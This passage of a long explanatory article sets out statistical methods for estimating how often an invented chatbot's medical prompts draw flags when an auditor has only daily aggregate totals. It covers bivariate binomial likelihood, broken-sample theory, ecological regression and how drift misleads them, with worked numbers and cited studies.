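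When there are several categories, the slope of a line fitted to medical prompts alone is the difference between their flag rate and the average rate for all other prompts. To compare medical prompts with programming prompts, the auditor has to fit the number of flags to all the category totals together. Each coefficient is then the flag rate of one category, and the difference between medical and programming prompts is 19 percentage points instead of 16.67.

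### Estimating the joint share by maximum likelihood

An auditor can also estimate r from a series of totals by maximum likelihood, a standard statistical method, instead of using covariance. The auditor calculates how probable the whole series would be for each possible value of r and chooses the value that makes it most probable.

The method requires the probability of each possible pair of totals, given by what statisticians call the bivariate binomial distribution. Biswas and Hwang (2002), in *A new bivariate binomial distribution*, trace it to a 1935 paper by Aitken and Gonin and credit Hamdan with working out its properties in a series of papers. In 1971 Hamdan and Martinson derived maximum-likelihood estimates for data in which all four cells of each table are known. Hamdan and Nasro (1986), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of the parameters of the bivariate binomial distribution*,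 did the same for data in which only the marginal totals are known, as they are for an outside auditor. They found explicit formulas for p and q but had to search for r numerically.

Researchers have faced a similar problem in estimating transition probabilities from aggregate counts. A market researcher may know how many customers each brand had in January and in February, but not which customers switched. The January brand corresponds to the prompt category and the February brand to the output label. With enough months of totals, the researcher can estimate the switching rates from how the totals change.

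Hamdan and Nasro assumed that all batches were the same size. Shang, Tsao and Zhang (2025) dropped that assumption in *Estimating the Joint Distribution of Two Binary Variables with Marginal Statistics*. They wanted to simulate clinical trials realistically, and published trials often report how many patients smoked and how many were men, but not how many of the men smoked.

Suppose a batch has n records, x medical prompts and y flags, and let z be the unseen number of records that are both. If z were known, the probability of the table would be

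n! / [z! (x − z)! (y − z)! (n − x − y + z)!] × r^z (p − r)^(x−z) (q − r)^(y−z) (1 − p − q + r)^(n−x−y+z).

The fraction is the number of orders in which the four kinds of record could have arrived, and the rest of the expression is the probability of any one order. Since z is unknown, Shang and colleagues sum the expression over all possible values of z. Vorobyev and Golovkov note that these values run from max(0, x + y − n) to min(x, y), the Fréchet bounds written as counts. For a day with 100 medical prompts and 50 flags, the sum has 51 terms.

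A batch of two conversations is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose that one prompt was medical and one output was flagged, and that the auditor already knows p = 0.10 and q = 0.05 from a long series. Either the flag belongs to the medical prompt or it belongs to the other one. If r is 0.02, these possibilities have the following probabilities:

- the flag belongs to the medical prompt: 2 × 0.02 × 0.87 = 0.0348,
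- the flag belongs to the other prompt: 2 × 0.08 × 0.03 = 0.0048.

The factor of 2 accounts for the two possible orders of the conversations. The totals have a probability of 0.0348 + 0.0048 = 0.0396. If flags were independent of category, r would be 0.005, each possibility would have a probability of 0.00855, and the totals would have a probability of 0.0171. So these totals are more than twice as likely under the true value of r as under independence.

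Other totals favor other values. The next table shows the probability of the four commonest results for a batch of two:

| Medical prompts, flags | r = 0 | r = 0.005 (independence) | r = 0.02 (true) | r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0171 | 0.0396 | 0.0900 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.1700 | 0.1625 | 0.1392 | 0.0900 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.0850 | 0.0770 | 0.0522 | 0 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.7225 | 0.7310 | 0.7569 | 0.8100 |

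A batch with one medical prompt and no flag is evidence for a low r. A batch with a flag and no medical prompt rules out r = 0.05, because at that value every flag comes from a medical prompt. If the auditor had one batch with one medical prompt and one flag, and three batches with one medical prompt and no flag, the likelihood of all four would be 0.0396 × 0.1392³ at r = 0.02. The likelihood is highest at about r = 0.023.

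Shang and colleagues do the same with full-sized datasets. They estimate p by dividing the sum of the x totals by the total number of records, and estimate q the same way from the y totals. They then search numerically through the possible values of r, the only remaining unknown, for the one that makes the data most likely.

Their preferred confidence interval contains every value of r that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. For a 95% interval, this means every value whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. They also try the more common approach of estimating a standard error and assuming that the estimate is normally distributed.

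The likelihood and covariance methods use the same evidence. At r = pq, where the labels are independent, the likelihood increases with r exactly when the products (x − np)(y − nq)/n have a positive average. The two methods can still give different estimates, because the likelihood also depends on how much each total should vary and is maximized only over possible values of r.

### How well the method did in simulations

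Shang and colleagues tested the method in 20 simulated scenarios, running each one 1,000 times. Each scenario had 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 datasets, with either 100 to 200 or 800 to 1,000 records in each dataset. The correlation between the two labels was either 0.171 or 0.796.

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of runs. On average, the likelihood-based intervals contained it in 92.3% of runs and the intervals based on a standard error in 88.3%, so both kinds made the estimates look more certain than they were. The likelihood-based intervals contained the true value least often, in 86.2% of runs, with ten small datasets and a strong correlation. With 50 datasets, they contained it in close to 95% of runs in three of the four settings, but in only 88.3% with small datasets and a strong correlation.

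Shang and colleagues conclude that the estimate is accurate with 20 or more datasets of any size. For a related model, Biswas and Hwang had found that the estimated dependence was too high with few tables and close to the truth with 20 or more. However, the number of datasets an auditor needs depends heavily on the strength of the correlation.

With the strong correlation, the true r was 0.75, and independence would have given 0.616. The likelihood-based intervals from 50 datasets were only 0.028 wide on average, easily narrow enough to tell these values apart. With the weak correlation, the true r was 0.25, and independence would have given 0.21. The intervals from 20 datasets were about 0.17 wide, half the range of 0 to 0.35 that the marginal shares alone allow. Even with 50 datasets they were about 0.12 wide, and an interval of that width centered on the true value would still include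 0.21. The chatbot's correlation of 0.23 is much nearer to the weak case than to the strong one. An auditor with 50 days of totals could therefore easily fail to establish that medical prompts are flagged at a higher rate than other prompts, even though their rate is six times as high.

The same pattern appears when the two quantities are measurements instead of yes-or-no labels. Shang, Tsao and Zhang (2025), in *Estimation of Bivariate Normal Distributions from Marginal Summaries in Clinical Trials*, estimate the correlation between two normally distributed variables from each study's means and variances. With 50 studies, the average error was about 0.01 when the true correlation was 0.9, but about 0.11 when it was 0.1, which is larger than the correlation itself. They also tested the method on blood pressure readings from the UK Biobank, a large health database, treating its 22 assessment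 centers as separate studies. Their estimates were closer to the correlations in the individual records than those from a simpler method that used only the centers' means.

### A test on real patients

Shang and colleagues tested the yes-or-no method on six cancer studies, where they could check its estimates against patient records. They took the studies from Project Data Sphere, a platform for sharing patient data, and split two of them by US region to make 12 datasets. The two labels were whether a patient's body mass index was outside the normal range and whether the patient was white. In the records, both were true of 48.32% of patients. The method estimated 47.94% from the marginal totals alone.

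The method's error was only 0.38 percentage points, but assuming independence would also have come fairly close. Across all 12 datasets, 69.6% of patients had an abnormal body mass index and 72.3% were white, and multiplying these shares gives 50.3%. The association was weak and negative, and the method got its direction and rough size right. In the simulations with a weak correlation, however, intervals from 10 to 20 datasets were 17 to 21 percentage points wide. With so few datasets, the method's error would usually be much larger, so luck must have played a part.

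The datasets also don't fit the model very well. The model assumes that they all come from one population, but the share of white patients ranged from 56% to 83%. In the southern part of one prostate cancer study, 288 of 512 patients were white, which is about eight standard deviations below the number expected if the true share were 72.3% everywhere.

The result depends heavily on one dataset, a lung cancer study with 545 patients. It had the lowest share of patients with an abnormal body mass index (51%) and the highest share of white patients (83%), so it contributes strong evidence of a negative association. But this evidence comes from differences between lung cancer patients and the other groups, which reveal little about how the two traits are associated within a study. Without the lung cancer study, the same calculation from the published counts gives an estimate of about 51%, which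 wrongly implies a positive association. The true share would still be below 49%, because one cancer prevention study supplies 84% of all the patients.

The simpler covariance method would have exposed the problem. For these 12 datasets, the average of (x − np)(y − nq)/n is about −0.75, but with the pooled shares, r − pq can't be lower than −0.08. An auditor would know from this that the datasets couldn't all have come from one population with fixed probabilities. The likelihood search was limited to possible values of r, so its estimate looked reasonable even though the assumption behind it was false.

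## How many batches are needed, and do larger batches help?

The cancer studies supplied only 12 datasets, and in the simulations with a weak correlation, even 50 datasets left wide intervals. An auditor of the invented chatbot would therefore want to know in advance how many batches to wait for. If records are independent and the probabilities stay fixed, precision depends almost entirely on N, the number of batches. Once each batch holds a few dozen conversations, larger batches hardly improve it.

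### The standard error of the medical flag rate

The standard error is the typical size of an estimate's chance error. If the auditor knows p and q and uses the covariance method, the standard error of the medical flag rate r/p is approximately

√[p(1 − p)q(1 − q) + (r − pq)²] / (p√N).

M does not appear. With the chatbot's figures, the expression under the root is 0.004275 + 0.000225 = 0.0045, so the standard error is 0.067/(0.1√N), or 0.67/√N. For small batches there is a correction that shrinks as M grows. The table includes it and gives standard errors in percentage points:

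| | M = 10 | M = 1,000 | M = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 batches | 10.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| 365 batches | 3.9 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 batches | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 365 batches of matched records | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.007 |

Treating p and q as known is reasonable here, because a year of totals gives the overall flag rate to within about 0.04 percentage points. The formula also agrees fairly well with the simulations by Shang and colleagues. For a weak correlation and 50 datasets, it predicts 95% intervals for r about 0.13 wide, and the simulated intervals were about 0.12 wide.

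With a year of daily totals, a typical 95% interval for the medical flag rate would run from about 13% to 27%. That is enough to conclude that medical prompts lead to flags more often than the 5% average, but not to tell whether the rate is closer to 15% or 25%. With 52 batches, the interval would run from about 2% to 38%. An auditor who only wants to establish that medical prompts and flags are related, at the 5% significance level, needs about 150 batches for an 80% chance of success. With 50 batches, the chance is a little over a third. Reducing the standard error to one percentage point takes 4,500 batches, or more than 12 years of daily totals.

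The last row of the table shows how much information an auditor loses by not knowing which output goes with which prompt. A year of totals covers 365,000 conversations, but an auditor could estimate the medical flag rate just as precisely from about 1,300 matched conversations, 130 of them medical. Each day of totals therefore gives as much information about that rate as three or four matched conversations, and this would still be true if the chatbot had a million conversations a day.

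The standard error depends heavily on how a company divides up its records. Combining a year's 365 daily totals into 52 weekly ones would raise it from 3.5 to 9.3 points. Hourly totals would give 8,760 batches of about 42 conversations each and a standard error of about 0.7 points, if the probabilities were the same at every hour.

Flag rates are harder to estimate for rare categories, because the number of such prompts varies less from day to day and so changes the flag totals less. If 2% of prompts were about explosives and 20% of those drew flags, the standard error after 365 days would be about 8 percentage points instead of 3.5.

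### Why larger batches don't help

Each day's contribution to the covariance combines 1,000 true pairs of prompt and output with 999,000 false ones. The true pairs add 15 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4, while the false pairs add zero on average, with a standard deviation of about 67. Someone who could pick out the true pairs would see the association after one day, but the auditor sees only the sum over all pairs.

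With a million conversations a day, the true pairs would contribute 15,000 on average, and the standard deviation of the false pairs' sum would be 67,000. Increasing M a thousandfold multiplies the number of false pairs by a million, but their random contributions partly cancel, so their sum typically grows only a thousandfold, the square root of a million. The true pairs' contribution grows by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 15 to 67. More batches do help, because the false pairs' contributions also partly cancel across days.

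### What one very large batch can show

Statisticians first studied the case of a single batch. DeGroot, Feder and Goel introduced the broken sample problem in 1971 as a model of matching records in census data, according to *The broken sample problem revisited* (Jiao, Wu and Xu, 2026). Early work tried to recover the original pairs. In *On Re-Pairing Observations in a Broken Random Sample*, Goel (1975) showed that, for the distributions he considered, to get as many correct matches as possible one need only consider methods that pair the largest value on one list with the largest on the other, and the smallest with the smallest.

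In 1980 DeGroot and Goel studied how to estimate the correlation between two normally distributed quantities without knowing which values were paired. They suggested that such estimates are poor, but that it is surprising to be able to make them at all. They also proposed ways to estimate just the sign of the correlation. In the chatbot example, one batch reveals little even about the sign. If the day's totals for medical prompts and flags are both above or both below expectation, the auditor might guess that the association is positive. Excluding days when a total exactly equals its expectation, that guess would be right about 57% of the time.

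Bai and Hsing showed in 2005 that, under mild conditions, no method can estimate the correlation from one broken sample with an error that shrinks toward zero as the sample grows. They also considered a simpler task, in which the analyst knows what the joint distribution would be if the lists were related and only has to decide whether they are related or independent. They proved that under certain conditions no test can make both kinds of error vanishingly rare, and conjectured that some test can in all other cases.

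Jiao and colleagues proved the conjecture in work first released in 2025. For two lists of equal length and a fixed joint distribution, near-certain detection is possible if and only if the maximal correlation is 1 or the chi-squared information is infinite. Maximal correlation is the highest correlation achievable by assigning a numerical score to each value on each list. Chi-squared information takes the ratio of each combination's probability to its probability under independence, and averages the squared difference between this ratio and 1, weighted by the probabilities under independence.

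Neither condition holds for the chatbot, whose maximal correlation is 0.23 and whose chi-squared information is 0.05. Chi-squared information is always finite when the number of categories is finite. For two yes-or-no labels, a maximal correlation of 1 would mean that the flag always reveals the category, as when every medical prompt leads to a flag and no other prompt does.

The proof also shows why even a huge batch gives little information. As a batch grows, its totals, measured in standard deviations from their expected values, approach a normal distribution whose correlations don't depend on batch size. A large batch therefore gives only as much information as a single draw from that distribution. The formulas of Jiao and colleagues imply that if the chatbot's medical flag rate is equally likely to be 20% or 5%, with the same overall totals in both cases, no test based on one batch of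 any size can pick the right rate more than 56% of the time.

That is still slightly better than guessing. Jiao and colleagues show that, for a fixed joint distribution, some test on a large batch always does better than guessing unless the lists are independent. Many independent batches can therefore provide strong evidence together, even though one batch never does.

### When each record has many attributes

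A company could publish totals for many attributes of prompts and outputs, such as topic, language and tone. Jiao and colleagues analyze a model in which every prompt has d yes-or-no attributes and every output has d corresponding ones. Each prompt attribute has the same correlation ρ with its corresponding output attribute and is unrelated to all other attributes. If d is fixed, near-certain detection from one batch requires ρ to approach 1. If d grows, even a weak correlation can be detected with near certainty from one batch, as long as ρ²d grows without limit and the attributes don't become too rare.

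The test multiplies the two deviations for each pair of attributes and adds up the products, so each extra pair works like an extra batch. If the attributes in every pair were as strongly correlated as medical prompts and flags, 150 pairs of totals from one day would be about as informative as one pair of totals from each of 150 days.

Chatbot attributes don't fit this model well. A prompt about medicine is probably not about programming, and both topics may affect the same flag. The model is also for a narrower question than the auditor's. An auditor could pool 150 pairs of attributes to learn that prompts and outputs are related in general, but this wouldn't make the estimated flag rate for medical prompts any more precise.

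The test also assumes that the analyst knows which joint distribution to look for. *The broken-sample problem revisited II* (Gong, Wu and Xu, November 2026) drops that assumption for one kind of relationship, in which each output's numerical score is a weighted sum of d prompt attributes plus random noise. The analyst has to decide whether the scores depend on the attributes at all, without knowing the weights or which prompt produced which output. The attributes are independent and normally distributed, and the weighted sum has a variance of 1, so the noise variance σ² measures how much of the score is unrelated to the prompt.

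Here additional attributes make the task harder, because there are more weights to find and still only one score per output. With a fixed number of attributes, near-certain detection requires the noise to shrink toward zero. If the number of attributes grows slowly, the noise limit is on the order of 1/(d log d). Below that limit, Gong and colleagues can detect the relationship and estimate the weights accurately, even when nobody could match more than a negligible share of the individual records. At noise levels a constant factor higher, no method does better than guessing at detection or estimation.

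These results are unlikely to help an auditor with one large batch. They hold when d is much smaller than log n/log log n, where n is the number of records, and this expression is only about 5 for a million records. The noise also has to be low, but in the chatbot example prompt category accounts for only about 5% of the variance in flags, so the noise variance is about 18 times the variance that the category explains. Gong and colleagues also ran simulations with three attributes and 1,000 records, comparing three tests on 200 related and 200 unrelated datasets at each noise level. A test that compares whole distributions did best at low noise, and tests based on averages did better at moderate and high noise. All three became less reliable as the noise increased.

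### Adding up every possible pairing

The obvious way to combine evidence from many batches is to calculate the exact likelihood. For each possible pairing of prompts with outputs in a batch, the analyst calculates the probability of the resulting records, then averages these probabilities.

The calculation is simplest with probability ratios. Let g(x, y) be the probability that a record has prompt category x and output label y, divided by what that probability would be if category and label were independent. For the chatbot, g is

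- 0.02/0.005 = 4 for medical and flagged,
- 0.08/0.095 = 0.842 for medical and unflagged,
- 0.03/0.045 = 0.667 for other and flagged,
- 0.87/0.855 = 1.018 for other and unflagged.

Suppose a batch of two conversations has one medical prompt and one flag. If the flag belongs to the medical prompt, the product of the ratios is 4 × 1.018 = 4.07. If it belongs to the other prompt, the product is 0.842 × 0.667 = 0.56. The average of the two products is 2.32, so these totals are 2.32 times as probable as they would be under independence. The direct calculation in the previous section gave the same factor (0.0396 / 0.0171).

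Two conversations allow two pairings, ten allow about 3.6 million, and a thousand allow a number with 2,568 digits. With only two categories and a flag, the analyst can use the 51-term sum from the previous section instead. That shortcut becomes much less useful with many categories and labels, and fails if the lists contain measured values, such as the length of each prompt and answer. The sum over all pairings is then the permanent of a matrix, which nobody knows how to compute both exactly and efficiently. Jiao and colleagues point out that a randomized algorithm can approximate it, but its running time grows roughly with the tenth power of the batch size. Going from 10 records to 1,000 would multiply the running time by about 10²⁰.

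### Scoring one prompt and one output at a time

*Density estimation from batched broken random samples* (Bi, Schmitzer and Stier, 2026) avoids the sum over pairings. One of its applications is microscopy. An image shows many copies of two proteins, and biologists want to know whether the proteins form pairs or are close together only because the cell is crowded. Each image is a batch, and each protein's positions form one of the two lists.

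Their method starts with one prompt and one output drawn at random from the same batch of M records. The chance that they belong together is 1/M, and in that case the probability ratio for the combination is g(x, y). Otherwise they come from different records and are independent, so the ratio is 1. Overall, the ratio is

(1/M) × g(x, y) + (M − 1)/M.

For each batch, the analyst calculates the logarithm of this ratio for all M² combinations of a prompt and an output. The analyst then adds the logarithms across all batches and chooses the joint distribution that gives the highest total. This maximizes a pseudo-likelihood rather than a true likelihood, because adding the logarithms treats the combinations as independent even though each prompt appears in M of them.

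On a day with 1,000 conversations, 110 medical prompts and 55 flags, there are 110 × 55 = 6,050 combinations of a medical prompt with a flagged output. Each has a ratio of 4/1,000 + 999/1,000 = 1.003, which is almost no evidence. Over all million combinations, the logarithms add up to 0.14 for the true joint distribution, compared with 0 for independence. With 45 flags instead of 55, the total would have been −0.20, so a single day is only slight evidence for or against an association.

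For two yes-or-no labels, the method leads back to a familiar estimate. When M is large, every ratio is close to 1, and the approximation log(1 + u) ≈ u − u²/2 turns the score for one batch into

[c × S − c²/2] / [p(1 − p)q(1 − q)],

where c is the candidate value of r − pq and S is (x − Mp)(y − Mq)/M for a day with x medical prompts and y flags. The total over all batches is highest when c equals the average of S, which is the covariance estimate. An auditor with a simple table therefore gains almost nothing from the pseudo-likelihood. It is more useful for measured values or for tables with some known structure.

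Bi and colleagues also prove that large batches do no harm. They had reason to doubt this, because as M grows the two lists in a batch look more and more like independent samples, which suggests that the information per batch might fall to zero. Their theorem concerns the distance between the estimate from N batches and the value that the method would reach with unlimited batches. For small t and large enough M, the probability that this distance is at least t is no more than

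C₁ exp(−C₂ min{t²N, t√N}),

where C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on neither M nor N. To keep the same guarantee for an error half as large, the analyst needs four times as many batches. The theorem does not give values for the constants or say how large M has to be, so it can't tell an auditor how many days are enough. The standard error formula can, at least for a simple table.

The proof assumes that batches are independent, as are the records within them. It also assumes that the analyst knows the marginal distributions, which Bi and colleagues justify by noting that all M × N values are available for estimating them. The candidate joint distributions must form a family with a limited number of parameters, each with a bounded range, and g must be bounded and vary smoothly with the parameters. Finally, for large batches, one candidate with parameters inside these ranges must fit better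 than all others, and the fit must worsen noticeably as the parameters move away from that candidate's values.

The chatbot meets these conditions if its records are independent. The only unknown is r, which lies between 0 and 0.05, and g can't exceed 10. But the theorem excludes values at the edge of the range, so it doesn't cover a category that never draws flags. An auditor may particularly want to confirm that case. If the true distribution is not in the family, the estimate from large batches approaches the member with the smallest average squared difference in g, and extra batches won't remove the remaining error.

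In one numerical test, Bi and colleagues scattered points at random over a square, placed a partner near each one, and estimated the typical distance between partners from the two sets of points without using the pairings. They used batches of 2, 10, 50 and 250 pairs, and either 20 or 200 batches. The estimates varied less with 200 batches than with 20, and in a larger set of simulations their relative spread fell roughly in proportion to 1/√N. When partners were very close together, larger batches helped at first, because the points' positions effectively revealed which ones were partners. This advantage faded as the square filled with points. A test with two normally distributed quantities and a correlation of −0.5 gave very similar results.

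### An earlier method for batches

Beier, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Operators from Batches of Unpaired Points via Entropic Transport Kernels*, use a different approximation. They treat outputs from the same batch as independent once the prompts are known. Any of the M prompts could have produced a given output, so for each output they average g over all M prompts and take the logarithm. They then add up the results for all outputs.

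For the chatbot, this means predicting each day's flags from that day's mix of prompts. On a day with 110 medical prompts, the predicted flag rate is (110 × 0.20 + 890 × 0.0333)/1,000 = 5.17%, and the method evaluates the day's flags as if each output had that chance of being flagged. This is almost the same as fitting a straight line to the daily counts of flags and medical prompts.

Bi and colleagues concede that the 2024 approximation is arguably more accurate than their own, but they chose theirs because it is easier to analyze. For the chatbot, the difference is small. With 365 batches of 1,000, the standard error of the medical flag rate is about 3.5 percentage points with their method, 3.3 with the 2024 approximation and 3.2 with the exact likelihood. Switching from their method to the exact likelihood reduces the standard error about as much as extending the series from 365 days to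 450.

Beier and colleagues prove that their estimate approaches the true joint distribution as N grows, but they don't prove how fast. Their evidence about large batches comes from simulations in which points on a circle either stay roughly where they are or jump a fixed distance. As M increased, the error first fell, then rose slightly and leveled off. Bi and colleagues' theorem covers only their own pseudo-likelihood, so it doesn't prove that the older method also stays stable.

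The older method can also estimate a joint distribution without assuming a particular family of distributions, by smoothing over nearby values, but the analyst has to choose how much to smooth. In the simulations, too little smoothing broke the estimate into spurious spikes, and too much merged the two possible movements of the points into one. Beier and colleagues could find the best setting because they knew the true distribution. An auditor with a handful of prompt categories doesn't need smoothing, but one who wanted to relate the lengths of prompts and answers would have to choose a setting without knowing the true distribution.

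## What happens when usage or the model changes between batches?

So far, we have assumed that the mix of prompts and the flag rates stay the same from day to day. Real traffic changes, as Anthropic's figures on weekend use and tax questions show. Such changes, known as drift, also make the two totals move together. If only the mix of prompts drifts, an auditor can still recover the flag rates, and much more precisely than without drift. But if the flag rates change along with the mix, the same calculation can give a precise answer with the wrong sign.

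### Chance variation and drift

Suppose the medical share of the invented chatbot's prompts varies from day to day around its mean of 10%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Nearly all days then fall between 8.5% and 11.5%. The flag rates stay at 20% for medical prompts and 3.33% for others. The covariance of the two totals now has two parts:

cov(X, Y) = D × p(1 − p) × M + D × s² × M²,

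where D is the difference between the flag rates (0.167) and s is the standard deviation of the medical share (0.005). A further term, D × s² × M, is too small to matter here.

The covariance has one part that grows with M, which comes from the chance variation the batch method relies on, and another that grows with M², which comes from drift. On a day when the medical share is half a percentage point above its mean, the expected number of medical prompts is 0.005M higher and the expected number of flags is 0.005 × D × M higher, so the product of the two deviations grows with the square of the batch size. Drift therefore adds less to the covariance than chance does in small batches and more in large ones. At M = 3,600, each adds 54.

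With 1,000 conversations a day, chance contributes 15 to the covariance and drift adds about 4. The covariance method attributes all of it to chance, so it estimates a medical flag rate of 24% instead of 20%. Above 7,200 conversations a day, the estimate exceeds 50%, the highest rate that the totals allow. With a million conversations a day, the estimate is 4,187%, or about 42 flags for every medical prompt. The impossible covariance in the cancer studies similarly arose from differences between the groups of patients.

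### A changing mix makes the slope more precise

An auditor can avoid this error by fitting a straight line to the daily totals. The slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the medical total, which is p(1 − p) × M + s² × M². Drift increases the covariance and the variance in the same proportion, so the slope equals D at every batch size. Each extra medical prompt still adds 0.167 to the expected number of flags, whether it arrived by chance or because more people were ill that week.

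Drift in the mix even helps the auditor. The standard error of the slope is 0.033 with 365 batches of 1,000 conversations, but only 0.002 with 365 batches of a million. In the larger batches, drift raises the standard deviation of the medical total from 300 to about 5,000, while the flags vary by only about 210 around the line. The standard error of the medical flag rate falls to 0.2 percentage points, compared with 3.3 if the mix had stayed constant. An auditor would need about 400,000 matched conversations to do as well. Large batches help here because their totals reflect each day's mix almost exactly.

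Social scientists call this method ecological regression, or Goodman's regression, after a 1953 paper by Leo Goodman. They usually apply it to places instead of days, for example using each district's racial makeup and election result to estimate how racial groups vote. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, explain why a straight line is the right shape. The overall rate in any district is exactly the average of the groups' rates, weighted by the groups' shares. If the groups' expected rates don't depend on those shares or on the district's size, a line fitted across the districts recovers those rates. Goodman warned against assuming that this condition holds.

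The condition allows flag rates to vary from day to day, as long as the changes aren't correlated with the mix or the batch size. Unrelated changes make the estimates noisier. With a million conversations a day, if the rate for non-medical prompts varied independently of the mix with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, the standard error of the medical flag rate would rise from 0.2 to about 0.9 points. Larger batches would not reduce this error much, but more days would.

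One unusual batch can also distort the fitted line. Kuriwaki and McCartan simulated 20 voting precincts in which one group's true rate was 50.8% and the line's estimate was 50.9%. They then added a precinct where the group made up 90% of residents and had a rate of 100%. The group's true overall rate rose only to 53%, but the estimate was now more than 40 percentage points too high. A chatbot's data could include a similar outlier if an outage cut off most users for a day but left a hospital's traffic running.

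### When flag rates change with the mix

Now suppose the medical flag rate stays at 20%, but the rate for other prompts falls by 0.2 percentage points for every point that the medical share rises. On a day with 11% medical prompts, other prompts have a flag rate of 3.13% instead of 3.33%. A change this small would be hard to notice, but it can reverse the auditor's conclusion:

| Conversations per batch | Covariance method's medical flag rate, fixed flag rates | Slope, fixed flag rates | Slope, changing rate for other prompts |
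|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 20.2% | 0.167 | 0.165 |
| 1,000 | 24.2% | 0.167 | 0.128 |
| 3,600 | 35.0% | 0.167 | 0.077 |
| 10,000 | 61.7% | 0.167 | 0.034 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,187% | 0.167 | −0.013 |

Above 45,000 conversations a day, the slope is negative, so the auditor would conclude that medical prompts draw fewer flags than others. With a year of data at a million conversations a day, the 95% interval would run from about −0.017 to −0.008. This excludes both zero and the true value of 0.167, so the auditor would be confident in the wrong conclusion.

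Smaller batches reduce the error because more of the variation between them comes from chance and less from drift. Hourly totals, with about 42 conversations each, would give almost the right slope if the medical share varied no more from hour to hour than from day to day. But people probably ask different things at night than during working hours, so hourly totals might drift more.

In very large batches, where drift accounts for nearly all the variation, the slope is approximately

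D + p × (change in the medical flag rate) + (1 − p) × (change in the other flag rate),

where each change is per point of medical share. In the example this is 0.167 + 0 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.013. Changes among other prompts matter nine times as much because those prompts are nine times as common. The medical flag rate would have to fall by 1.8 points for each point of medical share to cause the same error.

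Weekends can produce this kind of error even if no category's flag rate changes. In the earlier example, the non-medical prompts were divided into programming, with a flag rate of 1%, and everything else, with a rate of 4.5%. Suppose that at weekends programming falls from 30% to 27% of prompts, medical prompts rise from 10% to 11%, and everything else rises from 60% to 62%. The overall flag rate rises from 5% to 5.26%, so a line fitted to weekdays and weekends has a slope of 0.26 and implies a medical flag rate of 28%. The auditor has mistaken some of the effect of fewer programming prompts for an effect of medical prompts. Fitting all three category totals together would solve this, but only if their shares also vary in ways other than the weekly cycle.

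A news event can change the prompts within a category. If a drug recall raises the medical share from 10% to 15%, and only 2% of the extra prompts are flagged, the medical flag rate that day falls to 14%. The slope between this day and a normal one is 2% − 3.33%, or −0.013 again. This slope compares the recall questions with the prompts they replaced, and does not measure the flag rate for the medical questions that people ask every day.

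Model updates can affect every category at once. Suppose an update halves both flag rates just as the medical share rises from 9.5% to 10.5%. With large batches, a line through both periods has a slope of about −2.4, which would mean that each extra medical prompt removes more than two flags, which is impossible. An auditor who knows the date of the update can fit the two periods separately. A filter that the company tightens gradually is harder to handle because there is no date at which to divide the data. If it adds 0.1 percentage points to every flag rate over a year in which the medical share rises by one point, the trend adds 0.1 to the slope, and the result looks plausible.

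### The ecological fallacy in election data

Robinson showed in a 1950 paper that a relationship between group totals may not hold between individuals. Assuming that it does is called the "ecological fallacy". Kuriwaki and McCartan illustrate it with the 1968 US presidential election, when the segregationist George Wallace won over a third of the vote in the former Confederate states.

In a survey, only 0.3% of Black respondents who had voted in the former Confederate states said they had voted for Wallace. As one would expect, he received fewer votes in South Carolina counties with more Black residents. In North Carolina, he received more votes in such counties, so a line through the counties would wrongly suggest that Black voters supported him more than others did. White voters there were more likely to support him if they lived in counties with more Black residents. This is equivalent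 to the chatbot's rate for other prompts rising with the share of medical prompts.

An analyst can recognize this fallacy only by knowing about Wallace and the survey. The county totals would look the same if Black voters really had favored him. A chatbot auditor may have no comparable knowledge of which prompts are likely to draw flags.

### Two explanations for the same totals

Jiang, King and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, show why more data can't settle the matter. They let each group's rate follow a straight line as the mix changes, so the model has four unknown numbers, a starting level and a trend for each group. The overall rate then follows a curve:

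overall rate = w₀ + (b₀ − w₀ + w₁) × share + (b₁ − w₁) × share².

Here b₀ and b₁ are the level and trend for the group whose share appears in the formula, and w₀ and w₁ are the level and trend for everyone else. The curve has only three coefficients, so the analyst can't determine all four numbers from it, however many batches there are.

The chatbot's misleading series has at least two explanations. The medical flag rate may be 20% every day, while the rate for other prompts falls as the medical share rises. Alternatively, the rate for other prompts may be 5.33% every day, while the medical rate is one-fifth of the medical share, or 2% on an average day. The medical rate on an average day is ten times as high in the first explanation as in the second, but both give the same overall flag rate at every medical share. For example, both give 5% when 10% of prompts are medical and 4.99% when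 11% are.

Bounds avoid this problem, but they can be very wide. In 1953 Duncan and Davis proposed calculating the possible range separately for each district and then combining the results. For the chatbot, this means applying the Fréchet bounds to each day. The upper limit for the medical flag rate is

Σ min(x, y) / Σ x,

where x and y are the day's medical prompts and flags. The calculation remains valid however much the rates drift. But on practically every day the chatbot has more medical prompts than flags, so the limit is still 50%, and the lower limit is still zero. As with the two model versions earlier, the upper limit would fall only if flags outnumbered medical prompts on some days.

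Jiang and colleagues narrow these bounds by adding their assumption of straight-line trends. Each group's rate must stay within its possible range at every share that occurs in the data, which limits how steep the trends can be. They tested this on 459 datasets with known answers, covering subjects such as literacy, mortality and voter registration. They kept a dataset only if the new range overlapped the Duncan–Davis bounds and those bounds were less than 70 percentage points wide. In the remaining 181 datasets, the new ranges were about 45% narrower on average and contained the true value in all but four cases. An analyst can apply both rules without knowing the answer, but the method would have given no result for the other 278 datasets.

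It would help the chatbot's auditor much less, because the mix varies too little to put tight limits on the trends. Even if the auditor knew the curve exactly, medical shares between 8.5% and 11.5% would allow medical flag rates from about 0.3% to 44%, only slightly narrower than 0 to 50%.

### King's model and its critics

In *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (1997), the political scientist Gary King combined regression with the Duncan–Davis bounds. In his model, each district has its own pair of group rates, drawn from a two-dimensional bell curve that is cut off at 0 and 100%. The totals restrict each district's pair to a line of possible values, and the model estimates the pair's likely position on that line. An auditor could use it to estimate a separate medical flag rate for each day, and each estimate would be consistent with that day's totals.

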